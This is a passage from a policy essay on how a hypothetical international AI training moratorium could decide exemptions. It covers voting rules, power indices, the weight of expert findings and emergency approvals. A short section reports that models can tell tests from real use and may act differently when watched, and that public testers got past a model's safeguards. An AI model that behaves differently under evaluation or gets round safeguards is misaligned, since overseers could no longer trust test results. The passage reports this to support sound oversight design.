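| Consensus in a permanent committee | COCOM | 19 January 2028 | Any state |
| Silence | UN basic expenses, with one objection enough | 6 January 2028 | Any state that objects in time |
| Three-quarters majority | WTO | 31 March 2028 | More than a quarter of the states |

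Under the methyl bromide calendar, a decision would take about ten months, more than three times as long as the training on 1,000 chips, even if Japan forwarded the application within three weeks. If Japan missed the 24 January deadline, the developer would wait until late 2029.

COCOM's members often took longer than its 18 days. Getting COCOM's approval added 40 days on average to American applications, and a similar delay here would mean a decision around 10 February. If China or the United States placed an indefinite hold, as members could in the Iraq committee, the developer might never get an answer. This would be less likely if holds expired after a short time and the objector then had to vote openly and give reasons tied to the exemption criteria.

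Three working days is long enough to check a request to pay someone's rent, but far too short to examine a model with 50 billion parameters. The experts could have 30 days to make a technical finding, and the states could then have another 30 to object. If no state objected, the developer would have its answer on 1 March. If refusing an exemption required consensus, as it does for basic expenses, Japan could block the refusal of its own project. A moratorium therefore shouldn't copy that part of the rule unless it excludes the applicant's government from the decision.

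The majority vote best protects the medical model against a single rival, if states are willing to use it. If they waited for consensus as long as they did over the COVID-19 waiver, the decision would come in September 2029. An agreement could prevent this delay by making the vote automatic on day 91, so that no government had to take the unfriendly step of requesting it.

Approval by silence is harder to defend for the safety experiment at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because governments with few AI experts might miss the danger and their silence would count as permission. The UN's distinction between basic and extraordinary expenses would fit these two projects fairly well. The medical model could go ahead after a favourable technical finding unless a state objected, while the safety experiment would need states to vote for it.

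## Should votes be equal or follow computing capacity?

Every state in the voting examples so far has had one vote. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, because it has most of the world's AI chips and would give up more than any other state. The main alternative is to give each state votes in proportion to its computing capacity, as shareholders do with their shares.

### The case for each

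The UN Charter treats states as sovereign equals, and most treaties give each party one vote for that reason. Equal votes also make sense if everyone is exposed to the harm. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, although the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A dangerous model could do as much damage in a country with no AI chips as in one with many, so that country's government has good reason to want a say in whether anyone trains it.

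But equal votes represent people badly. The 129 least populous UN members make up two-thirds of the membership yet have roughly 8 per cent of the world's population. Many of them have few AI experts, and the threats over the shipping agency's carbon price suggest that a large country can put heavy pressure on them over how they vote.

Supporters of weighted votes point out that a training limit restrains only states that could exceed it. If those states dislike the decisions, they can leave, and a moratorium without the United States or China would achieve very little. On this view, states with a lot of computing capacity need enough votes to make staying worthwhile.

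I think this argument supports less than its defenders want, because refusing a government an exemption only holds it to a limit it has already accepted. A government has a better complaint if other states exempt a rival's project over its objection, since the rival gains an advantage. That might justify a right to block exemptions, but it doesn't justify letting the state with the most chips approve its own companies' training runs.

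Weighting votes by compute would also give the most say to the states that gain the most from exemptions. If the home state in the earlier example had most of the world's chips, it could approve its harmful training run alone.

### Who has the computing capacity?

The latest estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records to work out where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, as of 27 October 2026, 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

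The American share is still rising. The United States obtained 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026) on the Taiwanese site Yam News. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

These figures count chips by location, and counting them by owner gives China a smaller share. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total and five American companies owned more than 70 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. Counting by owner would therefore give the American government many of its votes for chips owned by companies that might themselves apply for exemptions.

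The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 3 per cent of the world total, had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing power.

An older estimate, by Epoch AI, covers only large clusters of chips. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of their combined performance and China had 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese data are a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

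Counting data centres would be simpler but much less accurate. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But data centres differ enormously in size. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's AI site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's share could therefore be 5, 10, 15 or 18 per cent, depending on the definition and the date. If votes depended on that share, negotiators would argue over every choice of definition and date.

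### How often a vote changes the result

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting how often a member's vote changes the result. To calculate it, list every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a group if the group would fall short without it. The index is then:

member's index = groups in which it is decisive ÷ the sum of those counts for all members

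The American lawyer John Banzhaf used this measure in 1965 to criticise the board of Nassau County, New York. By his figures, the six seats had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest seats had enough votes to pass a proposal. The other three seats had five votes between them but could never change a result, so their index was zero.

Suppose a moratorium has 12 members. The first has 75 per cent of the group's computing capacity, the second has 15 per cent and the other ten have 1 per cent each. If votes follow capacity, the first member wins every vote under a simple majority, so its index is 100 per cent and everyone else's is zero. A two-thirds quota makes no difference, since 75 per cent is still enough. The United States, with 72 per cent in the October 2026 estimate, could also decide alone under either rule.

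This undermines the argument from consent, because China would have no reason to join a voting system in which its 15 per cent of the vote never affected the outcome.

Taking square roots is a common way to make voting weights less unequal. The first state then has 8.66 votes (about 38 per cent of the total), the second has 3.87 (about 17 per cent) and the others have one each (about 4 per cent). A simple majority of the 22.53 votes requires more than 11.27.

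The first state can now win with the second, or with any three small states. The second state can win without the first only if it has eight small allies. To count how often the first state is decisive, go through the 2,048 ways in which the other 11 could vote:

- If the second state votes yes, the first is decisive when no more than seven small states vote yes. That happens in 968 ways.
- If the second state votes no, the first is decisive when at least three small states vote yes. That also happens in 968 ways.

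The first state is decisive 1,936 times. The same method gives 112 for the second state and 72 for each small one. These counts add up to 2,768, so the first state's index is 1,936 ÷ 2,768, or about 70 per cent. The second state has 17 per cent of the votes but only 4 per cent of the influence.

With a two-thirds quota, a proposal needs 15.02 votes. The first state is decisive 1,144 times, the second 792 times and each small state 120 times.

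| Voting rule | First state | Second state | Each small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, either quota | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Votes by capacity, either quota | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square roots, simple majority | 69.9% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Square roots, two-thirds | 36.5% | 25.3% | 3.8% |

The higher quota spreads influence more evenly, but it also gives the first state a veto. The other members have 13.87 votes combined, which is enough to approve an exemption without the first state under a simple majority but not under the higher quota.

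The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so its results can change greatly if states vote in blocs. If the ten small states always voted together under square-root weights, their bloc would have ten votes. Any two of the bloc, the first state and the second state could then form a simple majority, so each would have a third of the influence. With a two-thirds quota, a proposal would pass if and only if the bloc and the first state both supported it, so the second state's index would fall from 25 per cent to zero.

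The usual justification for square roots doesn't apply to chips either. The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked it out in 1946 for delegations that represent people. A voter's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the country's population, so giving each delegation votes in proportion to that square root makes individual voters about equally powerful. Chips have no opinions to represent, so for computing capacity the square root is only a convenient way to shrink a large gap.

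### What it would cost to buy a bad exemption

The voting rule also affects how many allies a state must win over to get a harmful project approved. The run that brings its home state a net gain of 30 causes a loss of 230 for the rest of the world. If the other 11 members share that loss equally, each loses about 21, and an informed government would want at least that much in return for a yes vote.

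If votes are proportional to computing capacity and the home state is the largest, it needs no allies and pays nothing. Under square-root weights and a simple majority, it needs only the second-largest state. It can pay that state 21 and still gain 9, while ten small states get no compensation for their losses. If the quota rises to two-thirds, it needs the second-largest state and three small ones, which would cost about 84. Under one state, one vote, it needs six allies for a simple majority, which would cost about 125. These last two amounts are far more than the project is worth to the home state.

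The numbers depend on governments knowing what they would lose. A small state that underestimates the danger might sell its vote for much less than 21.

If votes follow capacity, barring the applicant's government from voting could let one other state decide alone. Without the first state's 75 votes, the second state would have 15 of the remaining 25. In practice, China would decide on American exemptions and the United States on everyone else's, which neither country is likely to accept. Under square-root weights, the second state would still need four small allies.

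### Double majorities and other compromises

Existing organisations combine equal votes with extra influence for the most important states in several ways. The Montreal Protocol is the closest to the AI case because its voting rule originally gave weight to the activity being restricted. Under the 1987 text, changing the controls on a chemical required two-thirds of the voting parties, which together had to account for at least half of total consumption. The largest consumers were rich countries. In 1990, while trying to attract China and India, the parties agreed to replace the consumption test. If consensus fails, the rule now requires two-thirds of all parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.

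An AI moratorium could require a majority in each of two groups, one for states with a lot of computing capacity and one for the rest. In the 12-member example, the first group would contain only the United States and China, so a majority would require both. Each would therefore have a veto, as on MIRI's two-member Executive Council, but they would also need the votes of six of the ten small states. The United States and China would each have an index of 19 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for each small state. If the high-capacity group had five members instead, three would make a majority and neither superpower could block a project alone.

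In the Council of the European Union, national ministers can usually pass a law with the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it under the population test, so Germany, France and Italy can't stop one by themselves, even though they have nearly half the population.

If computing capacity replaced population, the first state in the example would usually be needed to reach 65 per cent. But nine of the other 11 states could approve an exemption over its objection, because fewer than four states would oppose it. The first state's index would be 23 per cent and every other state's 7 per cent. The small states would do well, but the second state's 15 per cent of capacity would count for no more than a small state's 1 per cent.

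The International Monetary Fund gives each member the same small number of votes, then adds many more based on its financial quota, which partly reflects the size of its economy. A simple majority decides most matters, but the biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the total vote. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, making it the only country that can block those decisions alone.

An 85 per cent threshold would work very differently if votes followed computing capacity. The first state would need ten more votes, which it could get from the second state or from all ten small ones together. The first state would have an index of 49.8 per cent and the second 49.7 per cent, although the first has five times the capacity. Each small state would have about one-twentieth of 1 per cent. The rule would be almost the same as requiring both superpowers to agree.

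The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for technically advanced states but gives every board member one vote and no state a veto. The outgoing board designates some of the 35 members, normally 13, from the states most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide or in their region. The general conference elects the other 22.

This arrangement needs no exact measure of nuclear capacity, but someone has to decide which country is most advanced. In 1977 the board took the African seat from South Africa, which had the continent's most developed nuclear industry, and gave it to Egypt because opposition to apartheid outweighed the technical criterion. Governments might similarly argue over whether a country with many rented chips is more advanced than one with fewer chips and better researchers.

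Of these voting models, the two-group majority seems to me the best fit for exemptions. It lets states with large computing capacity block an exemption they consider dangerous without letting them grant one to themselves. The risk is that the large-capacity group may be so small that each member has a veto.

### When capacity moves

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the world's capacity is less than a year old. Growth may be slowing, because quarterly sales of computing power have risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Even at that slower rate, total capacity would grow nearly a hundredfold in five years, the longest normal gap between the International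 Monetary Fund's quota reviews. A moratorium would probably slow this growth, but companies would still want chips to run the models they already have.

Voting weights that stay fixed for years would soon largely stop reflecting who owns the chips, and states that benefit from old weights have a reason to keep them. The International Monetary Fund's members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress didn't approve it until December 2015. Also in January 2016, the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened for business, with China holding more than a quarter of its votes. China's small share of the votes at the fund was probably one of its reasons for creating the bank.

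Frequent updates would avoid this problem, but they would let the United States reduce China's votes by tightening its existing restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. China would hardly agree to a voting formula that gave its main rival this power.

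States might also build computing capacity to gain votes. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so one percentage point is about 171,000 chips, which would cost more than $4 billion at roughly $25,000 each. Several governments could afford that, but growth elsewhere would quickly dilute their share, so they would have to keep buying chips to keep their votes. The moratorium would then reward members for acquiring the hardware they would need to break it.

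Square-root weights would make this easier, because small holdings earn more votes per chip. They would also reward a large state for moving data centres abroad. Suppose the first state in the example moved 3 per cent of the group's capacity to each of two small allies. Its own votes would fall from 8.66 to 8.31, but each ally's votes would double from one to two. The first state would then need only these two allies for a simple majority, instead of three.

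American companies already have commercial reasons to build abroad. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, for use by American companies and the Emirati firm G42, will have the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips by 2030. That is more than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world. The votes for this capacity would go to the United Arab Emirates if they were assigned by location, but would depend on who owned each part of the campus if they were assigned by ownership.

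Basing votes on declared computing capacity would give governments a reason to reveal chips they might otherwise hide, so inspectors would have a more complete list. But China might not want to declare smuggled chips, and other states might declare idle or obsolete ones to gain votes.

Broad groups are less sensitive to chip counts than exact voting weights are, because extra chips matter only to a state near the boundary. The parties could name the members of the high-capacity group in the agreement and require a majority in each group to change the list. A state then couldn't join the high-capacity group just by buying chips during a dispute over its own exemption. But existing members could also keep out a newcomer with a genuine claim, much as the US Congress held up the International Monetary Fund's reform for five years.

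## Should technical findings bind those who decide?

Most states would rely on the technical finding under any voting rule, so the agreement has to specify what happens when the deciders don't like the experts' conclusion.

### Five degrees of force

| Force of the finding | What the deciders may do | Who holds the real power |
|---|---|---|
| Purely advisory | Ignore it | The deciders |
| Advisory, with a duty to give reasons | Depart from it if they explain why | Usually the experts, if a court or other critic can test the explanation |
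| Presumed correct | Overturn it with a large enough majority | The experts, unless their opponents can assemble that majority |
| Negative finding blocks approval | Refuse what the experts accept, but not approve what they reject | Both, since each has a veto |
| Fully binding | Carry it out | The experts and whoever wrote their criteria |

The seabed commission's recommendations to approve a plan have the third degree of force, and CITES findings have the fourth. But a finding's legal status can be misleading. European fisheries scientists and medicines experts both formally give advice, but governments treat the two kinds of advice very differently.

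### What ministers do with advice on fish

Every year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much boats can safely catch from each fish stock in the north-east Atlantic. The European Commission proposes limits, and the EU's fisheries ministers set them in closed negotiations.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 of these limits with the scientists' advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and the excess averaged 20 per cent a year by weight. The excess fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, but ministers went above the advice about as often as before.

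The excess of catch limits over scientific advice kept shrinking. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2020), which uses slightly different figures, put it at 39 per cent for all EU waters in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2019. The Atlantic limits for 2020 were 4 per cent above the advice. Some stocks had recovered by then, so the advice may also have become easier to follow.

From 2001 to 2015, Spain and Portugal received catch limits 37 per cent above the scientists' advice, compared with 12 per cent for Estonia and 10 per cent for Finland. The scientists had recommended the deepest cuts for Spain and Portugal, and Carpenter and colleagues found the same relationship across the other countries. Advice seems to have had the least influence where following it would have cost the most. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation,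 unless of course you are arguing about another country".

These rankings are an imperfect guide to who lobbied for what. Sweden came top for 2020, at 32.5 per cent, even though it had supported the EU's deadline for sustainable fishing. Its ranking was almost entirely due to one herring limit that the Commission itself had proposed. But *Landing the Blame* (New Economics Foundation, 2019) reports that countries' negotiating positions closely matched their rankings in documents released for the previous year's talks.

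UK negotiators still depart from scientific advice on catch limits now that Britain has left the EU. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) judged that 31 of 79 limits for 2026 were in line with the advice, down from 36 a year earlier. Another 46 were not, and two could not be scored. Some of the 46 matched the advice on paper but applied to waters where boats habitually caught too much.

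Ministers sometimes have a defensible reason to set catch limits above scientific advice. If scientists advise a zero catch for depleted cod, and cod swim among healthy haddock, enforcing that advice could close the haddock fishery too. *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*, published by the Scottish Government, records that the EU and Britain agreed to look beyond advice on single stocks and to weigh social and economic effects. But the New Economics Foundation pointed out that the EU's ministers have never published evidence that economic need justified their higher limits. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether an exception was sensible or a favour to the fishing industry.

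Scientific advice has even less effect when states don't decide together. Britain, Norway, the EU, Iceland and the Faroe Islands have set separate mackerel quotas, and catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent over 15 years. ICES recommended a 77 per cent cut for 2026, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*.

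### Why the medicines agency nearly always prevails

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's expert committee gives an opinion on the drug's safety, effectiveness and quality. The European Commission then makes the binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. A committee of member states can block the Commission's proposal by a qualified majority.

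The EU's medicines agency legally only advises, but Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, found that it decides in practice. Up to May 2001, the Commission never proposed a decision that departed from the agency's opinion, and the member states' committee never rejected a proposal. Of 262 decisions, 253 were adopted in writing under a 30-day silence procedure.

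The same governments had behaved quite differently under the earlier system, in which each was supposed to recognise the others' approvals. They regularly refused. Their interests in medicines hadn't changed much, so the new rules probably explain a lot of the difference:

- The Commission has to justify any departure from an opinion. If it has scientific doubts, it must send the case back to the agency and cannot rewrite the opinion itself.
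- The law limits the decision almost entirely to safety, effectiveness and quality. A minister can't openly object that a drug would hurt a domestic competitor.
- Companies can sue, and judges examine the science. In 2002 a European court annulled the withdrawal of several obesity drugs because the experts had changed their minds without new evidence.
- An application runs to about 250,000 pages, and neither the Commission nor the member states' committee has scientific staff to check it.

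Fisheries ministers face fewer of these obstacles. They also bargain over tonnages, which are easy to raise slightly, whereas a drug either gets approval or doesn't.

The Commission has occasionally rejected the agency's advice. It refused to approve Orphacol, a treatment for rare liver disorders, despite favourable opinions from the agency and all 27 member states (Agence Europe, *Orphacol Court of Justice to rule in 2013*). The company had applied in October 2009. The General Court of the European Union annulled the refusal in July 2013 (*The General Court annuls the Commission's decision*, 2013).

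Those who decide can also resist a technical finding by asking for it to be reconsidered. In May 2024 the Commission asked the EMA to reconsider its negative opinion on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA's experts again concluded that nobody had confirmed that the drug worked, and the Commission ended its authorisation on 28 March 2025, as EMA's *Translarna* records. The drug stayed on the market in the meantime.

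The rules on who can sue also favour approval. A company can easily challenge a refusal in court, while a member state can challenge an approval but patients and doctors generally cannot. If an AI moratorium copied this arrangement, developers would challenge overly cautious refusals, but often nobody would challenge overly lenient approvals. Other states would need a right to challenge exemptions equal to the developer's right to challenge refusals.

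### When experts approve and governments can't agree

The EU uses a similar procedure for genetically modified crops, but with much more disagreement. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a crop, the Commission proposes a decision, and member states vote. Approval and rejection each need a qualified majority. Governments have repeatedly failed to reach either, which leaves the decision to the Commission.

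The case of 1507, an insect-resistant maize, shows how long the European Commission can delay a decision despite expert findings. Its developer, Pioneer, applied in 2001 for permission to have farmers grow it in Europe, and the food authority's experts found it safe. The Commission kept asking them more questions. *Orphacol* (García Molyneux, 2013) notes that the General Court ruled in 2013 that the Commission could not repeatedly ask for new opinions to excuse its failure to send governments a proposal.

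Ministers considered the maize in February 2014. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four, including Germany, abstained. Because votes were weighted roughly by population, the nineteen didn't have enough votes to reject it. The Commission said the law now obliged it to approve the crop, but it didn't. A vote in 2017 was also inconclusive.

The Commission usually does approve imported GM food and animal feed after a deadlock. National politicians can then tell voters that they opposed the crop and that Brussels let it in. The expert finding determines the outcome without any elected government defending it.

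Most opponents did not really dispute the toxicology. They worried about farming methods, corporate control of seeds or public opinion, none of which the food authority had assessed. In 2015 the EU changed the law to let countries ban the growing of an approved crop on their territory for such reasons, and 17 countries soon used it. That solution would not work for AI, because France can't keep out the effects of a dangerous model trained in Japan the way it can keep modified maize out of its fields.

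### What binding findings would gain and lose

The fisheries record is the best argument for giving findings more force. If a minister can change a number, people who want it changed will lobby the minister. Binding findings would remove that opportunity and save time. The Commission usually takes 67 days to confirm a medicines opinion, which is about three-quarters of the time needed to train the medical model on 1,000 chips.

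But making advice binding helps only if the advice is sound. *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), by researchers at GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre, argues that ICES repeatedly overestimated fish stocks and predicted recoveries that never came. It blames national pressure at every level of decision-making and proposes an independent institution whose catch limits ministers could not exceed. The Thünen Institute's *Has European fisheries management systematically failed* rejects this criticism and defends ICES as independent. If the GEOMAR researchers are right, making the existing advice binding would have given its errors legal force.

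Giving experts more power also gives everyone a stronger reason to fight over them. In 2018 the European Commission followed the European Medicines Agency's advice and refused to authorise the cancer drug Aplidin. Investigate Europe reported that the Commission withdrew its refusal in 2024 because of doubts about the impartiality of an expert with a stake in a competing treatment, and that the agency had to start its assessment again. The company gained more by challenging the process than it could have by lobbying ministers.

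Findings can also contain hidden value judgements. Gehring and Krapohl observe that more effective drugs generally have more side effects, and that there are several reasonable ways to weigh effectiveness against side effects. Suppose AI experts agreed that the medical model would save 5,000 lives a year and had a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic. They could not determine from their expertise alone whether to allow it. If they reported only "acceptable risk", governments would be accepting the experts' moral choice without seeing that they had made one.

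A rule under which only negative findings bind avoids some of this, but it also blocks more of the harmless projects. Suppose the experts would wrongly clear 20 per cent of dangerous projects, and states judging separately would wrongly approve 30 per cent. If a project needs both approvals, 6 per cent of dangerous projects get through. But if the experts clear 90 per cent of harmless projects and the states approve 80 per cent, only 72 per cent of harmless projects get through. The extra safety depends on states doing their own analysis. If they just trust the experts' finding, as European governments do with medicines, 20 per cent of dangerous projects get through.

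### What can anyone measure about a training run?

The parts of an exemption decision differ greatly in how well experts can answer them:

| Question | What experts can establish today |
|---|---|
| How much computation will the run use? | A good estimate beforehand and a check against chip records afterwards |
| Is the data centre secure? | Whether it meets a standard, but not whether a capable spy service would fail |
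| Would a smaller model do? | A partial answer from smaller trial runs |
| What dangerous things will the model be able to do? | Little before training, and an uncertain answer afterwards |
| Do the benefits justify the risk? | Estimates of each, but not how to weigh them |

The fourth question matters most, and tests of finished models show how hard it is to answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model would. Anthropic could not reach a firmer conclusion even with full access to the model and its own specialists.

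Precise-looking scores can still be uncertain. In November 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes about half the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If a moratorium banned models that could complete eight-hour tasks, this estimate would not settle whether Claude Opus 4.5 was legal.

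Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A reassuring result is harder to trust when a model can recognise a test, though this ability doesn't prove that the model will hide anything. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that the ability had become more common.

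Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. Within five days of the challenge opening to the public, several people had succeeded on all ten.

These results support giving findings of danger more force than findings of safety. If a tester gets a model to design a working pathogen, the danger is real even if the test was otherwise poor. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model is safe, because a better tester might succeed a week later.

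### Why states might reject the verdict

Governments may refuse to be bound even by good experts. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would let states relax a limit on training. A state might worry more about mass unemployment, and the council more about AI systems escaping control. The states together might also be more or less cautious than the council. They would see either disagreement as a loss of sovereignty, and so be less willing to join.

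The experts don't agree with each other either. Finke expects that a survey today of American and Chinese specialists on the main risks and remedies would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, which the parties would then have to agree to. One alternative is to ask a council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a specified safety problem.

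Less is at stake in an exemption than in relaxing the limit for everyone, so states might give experts more authority over exemptions. But they have been cautious about this so far. The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution on its scientific panel on AI asks for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel reviews existing research, covers only non-military AI, and has no role in approving projects.

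### Splitting the finding

States could make each part of a finding as binding as its evidence justifies. For the Japanese medical model, the calculation of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could bind everyone, since any government can repeat it. Making it binding would also stop states from bargaining over the figure, as fisheries ministers do over tonnages. A finding that the data centre failed the security standard could block the exemption until the developer fixed it.

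The experts would report a range of estimates for the model's dangerous capabilities, along with the tests behind it and any dissent. A favourable report could create a presumption in favour of exempting the medical model, which a state could challenge only with written reasons tied to the criteria. The states would still decide whether the lives saved justify the risks, and would have to put their names to that decision.

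AI experts should be able to declare that they are unable to assess a request, as the methyl bromide experts could. If they were asked in advance whether the experiment at 5 × 10^24 FLOP is safe, honest experts would probably have to answer that they can't tell. Counting that answer as a negative finding would forbid the safety experiments that might improve the tests, while counting it as a favourable one would let through the riskiest projects. The answer should therefore create no presumption either way, and the states should vote on the experiment knowing how little anyone can predict.

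## How can urgent training be approved without making a loophole?

A careful decision on an exemption takes weeks, even when nobody obstructs it. That could be too long if a new virus is spreading, or if attackers are using AI to break into hospitals faster than engineers can repair the damage. A moratorium would need a way to approve urgent training quickly, but that would give every developer a reason to call its project urgent.

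### When would an emergency need a new model?

In most emergencies, people would probably start with the models they already have. A training limit doesn't stop anyone from running an existing model, and engineers can give it new information, such as the genome of a virus, without training it further.

If that isn't enough, they can train it a little further. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of new data takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 12 minutes on 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues would require no approval for a run of that size. A moratorium that counts all of a model's earlier training toward the limit would need a small allowance for such runs, since many existing models are already over it.

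A large new run makes sense only if existing models can't do the job even after adaptation. This could happen if none of them was trained on the relevant biological data, or if the attackers have a stronger model than the defenders. The run also has to finish in time to help. Even with 10,000 chips, the medical model from the earlier example would take almost nine days to train. That might be acceptable in an epidemic, which lasts for months, but a cyberattack can spread around the world in a day. Only a company with about 100,000 chips could train the same model that fast.

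States could also approve a general biology model in advance through the ordinary procedure. Scientists could then adapt it within hours if an epidemic began.

### Twenty tonnes on notification

An emergency rule can let a state act first and face a review afterwards, or it can grant provisional approval that lapses on a set date unless reviewers confirm it. The difference matters most when the reviewers are late or can't agree, because the developer can keep training under the first rule but has to stop under the second.

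The Montreal Protocol lets states act in an emergency before their exemption is reviewed. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a state facing an "emergency event" may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it has notified the secretariat. The protocol's experts then judge the use by the same criteria as ordinary exemptions and report to the next meeting of the parties. The decision doesn't define an emergency or set a penalty for a state that claims one without good reason.

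It is unclear how often states have used the rule. Jamaica reported an emergency use of 1.5 tonnes at a flour mill in July 2016, in the second year after developing countries had to give up methyl bromide. That October, TEAP (2016), the protocol's expert panel, noted that flour mills had alternatives, such as heat and other fumigants, and that these had fully replaced methyl bromide in many countries. The review took only about three months, but the mill had presumably used the gas by then.

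One case can't show whether states abuse the rule, but it suggests that the ceiling limits the damage more than the review does, since a state with a poor excuse still can't use more than 20 tonnes.

But a fixed ceiling can become too generous. In 2005, the 20-tonne ceiling was about 0.15 per cent of the amount the parties first approved for ordinary critical uses. By 2025, the ceiling was seven times the only ordinary request, Canada's 2.85 tonnes. The parties can reconsider the figure when they review an emergency. An emergency ceiling in FLOP would need regular cuts as training methods improved.

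### 120 days, every year

The European Union's emergency rule for pesticides sets a time limit instead of a quantity limit. A member state may authorise a product for up to 120 days against "a danger which cannot be contained by any other reasonable means" (quoted in Lythgo and Gardi, 2021, *Emergency authorisations of neonicotinoid pesticides 2020-21*). The state informs the European Commission and the other members but doesn't need their consent. The Commission can then ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a review, and can forbid the state from repeating the authorisation.

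Governments have used this rule heavily for neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 because of the danger to bees and banned their outdoor use in 2018. Several states had repeatedly granted emergency authorisations since 2013, according to EFSA's *Neonicotinoids*.

The 120-day limit did little to prevent this, because farmers sow a crop once a year. Romania's 2017 authorisations for maize and sunflowers lasted 105 days, and those for *Brassica napus*, the species that includes oilseed rape, lasted 88. Both complied with the limit, and Romania could grant new ones the next season. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/152* (2020) records how long it took to stop even some of them:

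| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2014 | Romania begins granting emergency authorisations |
| 15 September 2017 | The Commission asks EFSA to review those of several states |
| 18 May 2018 | Romania reports new authorisations for *Brassica napus* |
| 21 June 2018 | EFSA reports that Romanian farmers had an alternative product for three of six combinations of crop and pest |
| 16 July 2018 | The Commission asks Romania not to repeat two of the three |
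| 18 September 2018 | Romania replies that they were justified |
| 3 February 2020 | The Commission forbids Romania to repeat them |

The European Commission allowed the third combination because the same products also protected maize from a pest for which farmers had no alternative. Its ban covered two insecticides, one plant species and two groups of beetle. Two weeks earlier, Romania had authorised neonicotinoids for maize and sugar beet seeds, according to *What's the buzz?*, a news report on the ban. In a parallel decision, the Commission stopped Lithuania from repeating authorisations for spring rape. The committees of member states gave no opinion on either ban, so the Commission acted alone.

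By contrast, EFSA's second *Neonicotinoids* review examined 17 authorisations for sugar beet in 11 states in 2020 and 2021 and found all of them justified. It found that farmers either had no alternative or risked making pests resistant to the alternatives.

The governments under review had supplied the applications, the evaluations and the lists of alternatives. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, had already objected to this dependence in the 2018 round. Its *EFSA shows its scientific limits by providing a low-quality assessment* also describes inconsistencies. For example, EFSA rated pheromones as highly effective against a maize pest in Hungary but didn't mention them for neighbouring Romania. PAN Europe also opposes these authorisations in court, but that example is specific enough to take seriously.

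### The court's answer came after the harvest

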